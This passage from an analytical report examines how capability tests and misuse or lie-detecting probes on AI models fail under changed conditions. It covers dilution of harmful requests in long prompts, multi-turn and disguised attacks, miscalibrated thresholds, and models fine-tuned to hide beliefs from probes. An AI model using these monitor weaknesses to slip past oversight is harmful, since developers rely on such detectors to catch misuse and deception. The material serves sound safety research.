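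Even a comparison under identical conditions depends on the conditions chosen. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget hides part of their advantage. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimate of the growth in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would, for example, shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. For the leading models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in the year.

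The case for maximum elicitation is that attackers and ordinary users don't have to use the tester's standard harness. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another LessWrong essay, argues that much of the practical progress during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses, and that METR missed it by testing models in its own software. A reply from METR's side said that METR had tested both. METR now lists both among the harnesses it can choose from after trying a new model on a small set of practice tasks.

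OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models in Codex at least once because many users will do so. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This may favour OpenAI's models, which are more likely to suit its harness. Using harnesses from several companies, which OpenAI's proposal allows, would reduce this problem. Designing the best harness for every model and task would reveal even more of what the models can do, but OpenAI considers this impractical at present.

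The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of potential misusers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some of the tools, numbers of attempts or limits they used, but the institute found no mention of elicitation methods from the other five. For one set of machine-learning tasks, Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both add up to about 32 hours, so the total alone would not be enough to interpret a failure.

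OpenAI leaves open how to choose a harness for misalignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The strongest harness is not obviously the right one for these tests. A harness that keeps an agent working for longer may also change which unintended behaviours appear, so a tester can't assume that results from short runs apply to long ones, or the reverse.

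### Expiry through falling costs

An inability argument often assumes a limit on what attackers will spend, even if nobody states it. Suppose a model fails at X with $10,000 of computing per attempt, and the developer considers it unlikely that attackers would spend more than that. The model still fails with the amount of computing tested, but the argument gets weaker as $10,000 buys more computing.

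Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate,

cost after t years = cost today × 13^(−t)

An attempt that costs $10,000 at the time of the test would cost about $770 a year later and $59 after two years. A year after the test, $10,000 would buy an attempt that originally cost $130,000, far outside the tested budget.

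Much of this fall comes from newer models. Roodman and Bye's main example is a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. So the 13-fold figure doesn't mean the tested model itself gets 13 times cheaper to run. An argument about what attackers can afford can stop holding without any change to the tested model, because attackers can switch to another one. If the argument covers only the tested model, it holds for longer, but it weakens as that model's price falls or someone builds a better harness for it.

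The rate is also uncertain for dangerous tasks, because the five benchmarks behind the estimate cover mathematics, science and games, but not hacking. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. After one year, the $10,000 attempt would cost about $130 at the faster rate and $2,100 at the slower one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gave an earlier estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. At any of these rates, a result that relied on cost would be out of date within a year or two.

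AISI's example gives a rough idea of the effect on success rates. If a fixed sum buys 13 times as many equally useful tokens, the token budget doubles 3.7 times. At 5.4 percentage points per doubling, the success rate would rise by about 20 points within a year, assuming that cyber tasks get cheaper at the same rate and the model can still use the extra tokens.

A tester can allow for this by spending more on the test than attackers would spend today. To cover attempts costing $10,000 for the next year, a tester would need to spend about $130,000 per attempt at the average rate, and about $1.7 million to cover two years. The margin is easier to afford for cheaper tasks. Thirteen times AISI's average of $10 is $130 per attempt, although a full test needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

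## A misuse detector trained on short prompts and used on long ones

Developers also run safety checks after release by scanning live traffic for attempts to misuse a model. The test conditions of such a detector include the data its developers used to train it and set its threshold. If real traffic differs from that data, the detector can miss most attacks or raise constant false alarms.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran into both problems at Google DeepMind, as they describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, but training on prompts that long is expensive, so the researchers trained nearly all the probes on short ones.

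### From token scores to an alarm

The probe takes each token's activations from a layer halfway through Gemini. The simplest design multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the token. A high score suggests an attack. Other designs first pass the activations through a small neural network. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so the probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that a language model would need to check the prompt.

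The detector then has to combine the token scores s_1 to s_n into one score for the prompt. The simplest way is to average them:

prompt score = (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_n) / n

An attention probe uses a weighted average. It computes a second number a_j for each token, which determines how much that token counts:

prompt score = [sum of e^(a_j) × s_j] / [sum of e^(a_j)]

Kramár and colleagues chose the prompt-score threshold that minimized a weighted average of three error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a small false-alarm rate would affect many legitimate users. With these weights, catching another 5% of attacks is worthwhile only if it raises the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts by less than half a percentage point.

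The data for setting the threshold contained only short prompts, so errors on long prompts had no influence on it.

### Dilution in long prompts

For the long test, Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before, after or inside large amounts of related code. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe that averaged token scores missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, while the attention probe missed 10.0% and 87.9%.

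Adding text to a prompt can lower its average token score even when the harmful request stays the same. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −1. With 200 other tokens, the average is (1,000 − 200) / 400, or +2. With 899,800 other tokens, it is (1,000 − 899,800) / 900,000, or about −1.

A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A harmless prompt in which every token scores −1 has an average score only 0.0013 lower than the long attack's, and the averages of real prompts would differ from one another by much more than that.

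Attention weights reduce dilution but may not overcome it. Suppose a_j is 5 higher for the harmful tokens, so each counts e^5, or about 148, times as much as any other token. The short prompt then scores +4.96, close to the maximum. In the long prompt, the harmful tokens have only 3% of the total weight, and the score is −0.81. To make up half the weight, each harmful token would have to count about 4,500 times as much as any other token. A probe can do very well on short prompts without learning such a large difference.

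In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the probe as raising too many alarms on long prompts.

### Maxima and rolling windows

One fix is to use the highest token score instead of an average. In the example, the highest score is +5 however long the prompt is. But adding text can never lower the highest score, so long harmless prompts tend to score higher than short ones. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a 400-token prompt has a 0.04% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

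*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes the same effect for detectors that check an agent repeatedly during a task. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is between 5% and 50%, depending on how the checks are related.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses windows of 10 tokens, with attention weights inside each window. With a plain average, one token at +5 among nine at −1 gives a window score of −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row at +5 give +5. The alarm therefore depends on a run of suspicious tokens, and the rest of the prompt can't lower the score.

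The table shows the percentage of attacks missed and the percentage of harmless prompts flagged. The moving average weights the newest token and the previous average equally, and the detector uses the highest value the average reaches.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
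| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Highest window (selected probe) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 13.6 |
| Highest token, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The 20-head design computes 20 different scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across all tokens, and adds these values up. It caught every long attack but flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. On short harmless prompts, it looked about as good as the other designs. The requests in the long harmless prompts came from the short test set, so the added code must account for most of the difference.

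The gap between 87.9% and 3.0% is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences in the table may not mean much. Nearly all the published percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts. The selected probe's 3.0% would then be seven misses, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 6%. Results for some of the designs that use the highest token score also varied widely between training runs.

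The selected probe was trained only on short prompts, but Kramár and colleagues developed its design in response to the failures on long prompts. On public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source, attention probes were among the best, slightly ahead of probes that used the highest token score. A developer who tested only on such data could reasonably have chosen an attention probe.

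The best way to combine token scores also depends on the task. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared several methods on texts of at most 512 tokens and reports an average AUROC of 0.95 using only the last token, 0.88 using the maximum and 0.85 using the average over all tokens. Taking the maximum prevents dilution, but it is not always the best method.

A combined error score can hide a failure on long prompts. The attention probe's combined test error was 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the attention probe tied for third place among 15 detectors while missing 92% of long attacks.

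### Training on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, so the attention design can handle long prompts if it has suitable training data.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. A company might accept that cost for one final probe, but it is a serious obstacle when comparing many designs. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. The best design missed 4.8% of long attacks after training on short prompts. This is a less strict test of transfer from short to long prompts, because AlphaEvolve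 received feedback based on some long prompts during its search.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A two-stage detector first scores each prompt with a probe, which settles the easy cases. The detector passes the prompt as harmless if the score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above a higher one. A language model decides the cases in between.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied this arrangement at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. The probes also worked well as a first stage. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use two-stage detectors that start with a probe.

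In the Gemini study, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. At the setting with the lowest error, the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix.

The second stage can correct the probe only when the probe is uncertain. In the dilution example, a long attack scores almost the same as a harmless long prompt. If the lower threshold is −0.5, the detector passes the attack as harmless without sending it to the language model. The first stage therefore has to handle long prompts well by itself.

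Language models can also miss attacks in long prompts. In the Gemini study, Flash missed 8.6% of attacks in short prompts and 6.1% in long ones, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 11.4% in short prompts and 55.4% in long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language-model monitors that were nearly perfect on short agent sessions. Two of them were barely better than chance on long sessions, which could not have been predicted from their results on short ones.

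In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tried to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. They tested 15 guardrails, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on harmful texts surrounded by Wikipedia passages. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of harmful texts detected fell from 76% to 25%. In a control, they filled the same length by repeating the harmful text, which removes dilution. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss seems to come from dilution and a smaller part from length. The guardrails differed greatly, with one falling from 86% to almost zero and another only from 84% to 69%.

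One repair is to split the text into segments and flag the whole text if the guardrail flags any segment. Chen and colleagues measured the result with F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. As the text grew longer, F1 for six guardrails fell from 83 to 40 without splitting, but only from 85 to 79 with it.

Checking a text in segments requires more computing, and each segment is another chance of a false alarm. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 segments of 256 words. If the guardrail had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless segment, it would flag about 72% of harmless texts of that length. The F1 results suggest that the actual rate was much lower on these texts, but Wikipedia passages are probably easier to recognise as harmless than, say, a long discussion of computer security.

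### Conversations and disguised requests

The repairs for long prompts did not solve the problem of attacks in which a conversation begins harmlessly and becomes malicious over several messages. The selected probe missed 26.3% of these, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The moving-average probe missed only 5.4%, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

Lack of data may be part of the reason. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 spread over several messages, and the data for setting the threshold contained no multi-message attacks. The harmful meaning may also depend on several messages together, in which case no single 10-token window would contain enough evidence.

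The second problem is disguised requests. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had reworded to hide their purpose, and Flash missed 20.7%. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector. Such attackers look for conditions under which it fails, so good results on a fixed list of attacks are weak evidence that it will catch them.

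### Simulated tools and real traffic

Some changes in conditions do much less damage. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built to detect cyber misuse by agents. The probe keeps a running summary of the session and updates it with every token. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each containing a request, an action or an explanation. The sessions had a median length of about 18,600 tokens, so the training data included much longer material than the short prompts in the Gemini study.

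The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. In a separate test on recorded attacks against Beam, it reduced the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this test doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to avoid it.

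Much of the training data came from a red-teaming campaign in which one model attacked another. The agent's tool calls ran on real software in some sessions. In others, a language model simulated the tool responses, which is cheaper but can produce contradictions in long sessions. Alfano and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of data worked on another. They measured performance with a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10%, where 0.5 is again chance.

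| Training data | Test data | Score | Score with better-matched training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool responses | Real tool responses | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Sessions by DeepSeek V4.1 | Sessions by Beam | 0.897 | 0.926 |
| Red-teaming campaign | Deployment and vendor data | 0.698 | 0.836 |

Training on simulated tool responses lowered the score by only about 0.01, which could be due to chance. The drop on deployment and vendor data was more than ten times as large. In that comparison, the better-matched training set mixed campaign, deployment and vendor data. It contained slightly fewer chunks than the campaign set, so the number of chunks does not explain the improvement, though the sets may have differed in length and in their share of harmful chunks. Training on the mixture lowered the score on campaign data only from 0.937 to 0.930.

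The difference probably comes from what changed between training and use. Sessions with simulated and real tools came from the same campaign and used the same methods for producing requests and the same labelling rules. Much of the evidence of misuse is in the user's requests and the agent's replies, which probably stayed similar when the source of the tool responses changed. Deployment and vendor data had different requests and different harmless work, but the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

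The detector in the Gemini study failed on long prompts for a different reason. The harmful requests could look much like those in training, but they made up a far smaller share of the prompt, and the average score depends directly on that share. A developer could have predicted this failure from the formula and fixed it by combining the scores differently. No such calculation would have predicted the drop from campaign to deployment data, and fixing that drop required new examples.

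These explanations rest on two studies of cyber misuse, which used different models and measures of performance. Misuse in a new setting may also still be harder to detect after that setting is added to the training data. The final Reflection probe was trained on all the sources, but at the stricter of its two thresholds it detected 92.1% of harmful campaign sessions and only 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well it would work on other deployed systems.

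## Detectors that depend on the prompt they were trained with

The probes in the Gemini study failed on prompts much longer than their training data. Probes can also depend on the wording of their training examples, which is harder to notice. Developers usually train a probe on contrasting sets of text, such as honest and deceptive instructions, true and false statements, or harmful and harmless requests. The two sets tend to differ in other ways besides the intended one, and the probe can learn any of these differences. A finished probe is only a list of weights, so inspecting it doesn't show which difference it learned.

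### Training on opposite instructions

Examples of a model lying are hard to collect because nobody knows for certain what a model believes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using pairs of opposite instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues studied how much the choice of instructions matters.

To train such a probe, a researcher takes a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and inserts it into a conversation as if the model had written it. The model processes the statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher records the activations at every token except the last five, stopping at about "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. The recorded words are identical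 in both versions. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict which instruction the model received.

The probe therefore learns to predict whether the instruction was deceptive, while its users want to know whether the model is lying. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calculates how often these two labels agree when the model writes its own answers and receives each instruction equally often:

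agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

In Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% of the time when instructed to deceive, so its behavior matched the instruction in 78.5% of cases. The other 21.5% can be used to test whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to lie. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so no test on similar data from that model can distinguish a lie detector from a detector of deceptive instructions.

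As a control, Jayabahu inserted answers that made no claim about the fact in question, so the model never lied. A probe still distinguished the two instructions almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989 to 1.000) when the test reused situations and wordings from the training data. With new situations and wordings, its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.95.

### The choice of instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma experiment covered only three layers. Even so, two developers who use the same method with different instructions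 could get quite different detectors.

In the next experiment, Natarajan and colleagues looked for better instructions. They used a language model to write instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and overt lies, along with pairs that phrased honesty in general terms. They then tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
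|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The best general probe gained only 0.032, while matching the probe to the dataset gained 0.108. The larger gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the same results they then reported. Some of the datasets are small (one has 54 examples), and the best of many probes on a small dataset will score highest partly by luck.

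The differences between probes are not all due to luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also created test data for each of 16 types of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of them. But the matching probe ranked among the top three for only 8 types, so a developer who knows what kind of deception to expect still can't be sure which instructions to use.

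The standard probe did worst on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best matched probe reached 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson tasked with protecting the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie.

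### Two labels that agree in training

Jayabahu's main experiment shows how a probe can score below chance. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to give allies the correct bit and rivals the opposite one.

Suppose a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. In these, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. The probe could learn either one, or any mixture of the two:

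score = w × (true bit) + (1 − w) × (prescribed answer)

The table works this out for two values of w.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score if w = 0.8 | Score if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The score in the ally rows doesn't depend on w, so neither the training labels nor further tests on allies can determine w. With rivals, a true bit of 1 gets the score w and a true bit of 0 gets 1 − w. The probe with w = 0.8 ranks these two correctly and has an AUROC of 1, while the probe with w = 0.2 ranks them in reverse and has an AUROC of 0.

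Something close to the second case happened with a Gemma-2-9B model that Jayabahu had trained with rewards to play the game. It gave false answers to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, even though the first probe's score could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth from it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may have helped.

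An ally-only probe doesn't always fail like this. In two other models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Because the labels are ambiguous, either outcome is possible, and Jayabahu found no simple rule that predicts which will occur.

The wording of the system prompt used in training can determine how well a probe generalizes. Jayabahu wrote 14 variations of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals and trained a new probe for each, using only ally conversations. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe, trained under one further wording and applied unchanged to all 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variation, both the new probe and the unchanged one were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the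 unchanged one scored 0.986.

Training on both kinds of conversation removes the ambiguity in this game, but it requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have. The system prompt also states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation could still reach 1.000 in the later layers, but Jayabahu never got a model to deceive rivals reliably in that version. The experiment also doesn't show that the same ambiguity caused the 0.374 on MASK, and Jayabahu doesn't claim it does.

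### Harmful requests and the form of a sentence

Detectors of malicious prompts have a similar problem, because their harmful and harmless examples often come from different collections. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two published lists. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources for all seven models, which had between 4 and 72 billion parameters.

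On two new lists of harmful prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes detected between 0% and 43%. The worst probes were trained on harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions. One of these, on Gemma 3 27B, flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 1.2% of AdvBench, but 10.2% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless collection. A badly set threshold alone can't explain this, because a good detector wouldn't flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones at any threshold. Grammar may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas the harmful prompts in AdvBench are commands, like most of the harmless prompts in Alpaca.

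Wang and colleagues tested the influence of form more directly. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded a sample of them in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

The first half of this experiment, which shows that a prompt can keep most of its suspicious score after losing its harmful meaning, is stronger than the second. The recovery after rewording has another possible explanation, because the probes in the earlier experiment labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, even harmful ones. Rewording the harmful originals as well would have shown whether the probes detected harmless content or just labelled unfamiliar prompts harmless.

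Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time on four of the collections. The probes had therefore failed to pick up a distinction that the models could make.

A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar sources, with accuracy between 84% and 100%. The probes may not have relied on the same words, but a detector can score in the high nineties on such data without any understanding of harm, so a high score there is weak evidence of what the detector has learned.

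### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't reveal this problem. It splits all the examples at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. If one dataset contains only attacks, a probe can score well on it by recognising the dataset's style.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that help. With K datasets, the researcher trains K probes, each on all the datasets except one, and tests each probe on the one it has not seen:

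average score = (1/K) × sum over datasets of (score on that dataset after training on the others)

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applied this test to detectors of malicious prompts and reports that ordinary cross-validation overstated their performance by 8 to 16 percentage points across four models, and by 1 to 25 points for individual datasets. A classifier using only the model's activations could also identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy.

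However, recognising the dataset may not cause the drop in performance. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier work found no causal link between the drop and the dataset-specific features it identified. Despite this drop, the probes detected indirect attacks and attacks on agents better than the guardrail models Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 did at the same false-positive rate.

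*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested several types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets. The best type had an AUROC of 0.998 in ordinary testing and averaged 0.918 on datasets left out of training. Accuracy varied far more between left-out datasets (a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30) than between the folds of an ordinary cross-validation (about 0.01). The choice of dataset affected the results much more than the design of the probe, so a company can't assume that its own traffic will give a result near the average.

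Leave-one-dataset-out testing still only approximates deployment. The left-out dataset is usually another public benchmark, and it may share templates or even prompts with the training datasets.

### Truth probes and altered text

A developer might try to repair a failing probe by retraining it on the new kind of text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), using probes that separate true statements from false ones. On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, three methods applied to Llama 3.1 8B each had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The researchers then added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the sentences into the word order used by Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version.

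Performance fell even so. It fell further the more surprising the text was to the model, which Haller and colleagues measured by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Text that resembles the training data usually has a low perplexity, and typos raise it. Translation barely changed the perplexity but still lowered the AUROC considerably. Gemma 3 4B lost very little performance, while Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, lost performance fastest with the activation probe.

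Results on negation depend on whether a study retrains its probes. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues later trained new probes on the negated statements and saw almost no loss, so the information was available but the old probes did not detect it. When statements contained typos or were translated, even the new probes did worse, which suggests that the difference between true and false had become harder to read from the activations.

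One of the three methods used no activation probe. It asked the model whether a statement was true and used the probabilities of the two answers. This method also performed worse on altered text. But some of the alterations are unlike anything users would write, and heavy typos can make a statement hard for anyone to judge. The results are better evidence of how firmly the models represent facts than of how often a deployed probe would fail.

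### Designs that transfer better

David and Fomin improved detection of malicious prompts by adding an instruction after the user's message. The instruction is to begin the answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. A probe reads the model's activations at the end of the instruction, and the software then removes the instruction so that the answer the user receives doesn't change.

They tested the idea on three models with leave-one-dataset-out testing. The average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose score was already close to the maximum. AUROC improved in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The instruction also helped most of the probes that combine scores from many tokens, including attention probes like those in the Gemini study.

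An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of what the letters meant, worked about as well, adding 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma. The instruction can help the probe without using words such as "malicious". But this result makes it harder to say what the instruction does, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects real harmfulness. Wording still mattered in some cases. On Llama, asking for a classification by grammar added 2.0 points, while asking for one by length subtracted 1.6. An instruction to read the message carefully lowered the AUROC on one dataset from 83 to 63.

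Another approach gives the probe fewer inputs, so it has less opportunity to learn the quirks of one dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which these averages differed most. They then trained probes using only a text's position along the first three directions, instead of thousands of activation values.

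For most pairs of datasets, probes trained on one and tested on the other did better with these coordinates than with the full activations. Some probes did worse on new examples from their own dataset, which is acceptable if deployment will look different. Mahadik and Skapars tested only two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The characters and questions are also a kind of training prompt, and adding more characters did not steadily improve the results.

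*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from AISI, provides the best evidence that wording can matter little. Its probe reads a model's activations as the model answers yes or no to whether it lied in its last message. A second version asks whether the response was honest, and a third asks whether it was truthful. Median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82 for the original question and 0.79 for each of the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, and chance is 0.5.

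Each version was trained and tested with its own question, so this doesn't show that a probe trained with one question would work with another. The three questions are also much more alike than the instructions Natarajan and colleagues compared. For some models, the differences are somewhat larger than those between the medians, such as 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

All of those tests used models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, for example to assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. On these models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe and from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe trained on opposite instructions. The researchers trained new probes for every fine-tuned model, so the drop did not come from reusing probes trained on an earlier version.

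To find the cause, they gave ordinary models the same secret about the user's gender in a system prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later failure. The probe trained on opposite instructions was already near chance, so it apparently could not handle this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. Training that probe on more varied instructions, taken from Natarajan and colleagues, did not improve it in the main tests of prompted lying, where its median fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

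Even the fine-tuned models may be easier to catch lying than the models that matter most. Cooney and colleagues kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, because otherwise they could not be sure that the model was lying. It is unknown how well any of these probes would detect a lie that leaves no sign in the reasoning.

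## Alarm thresholds set on one kind of traffic and used on another

A detector needs a threshold before its scores can raise alarms, even if it ranks attacks well. Developers usually choose one by calibration. They run the detector on a set of harmless cases, sort the scores and take the score that only 5% of the cases exceed:

threshold = 95th percentile of the scores on the harmless calibration cases

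A threshold set to flag 5% of 200 harmless calibration cases flags ten of them. It will flag 5% of later harmless traffic only if that traffic's scores have the same distribution. Suppose the calibration scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold at 1.64. If real users' harmless prompts score half a point higher on average, the same threshold flags 13% of them. If they score a full point higher, it flags 26%. AUROC doesn't reveal this increase if attack scores rise by the same amount, because it stays the same.

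### Curated instructions and real users

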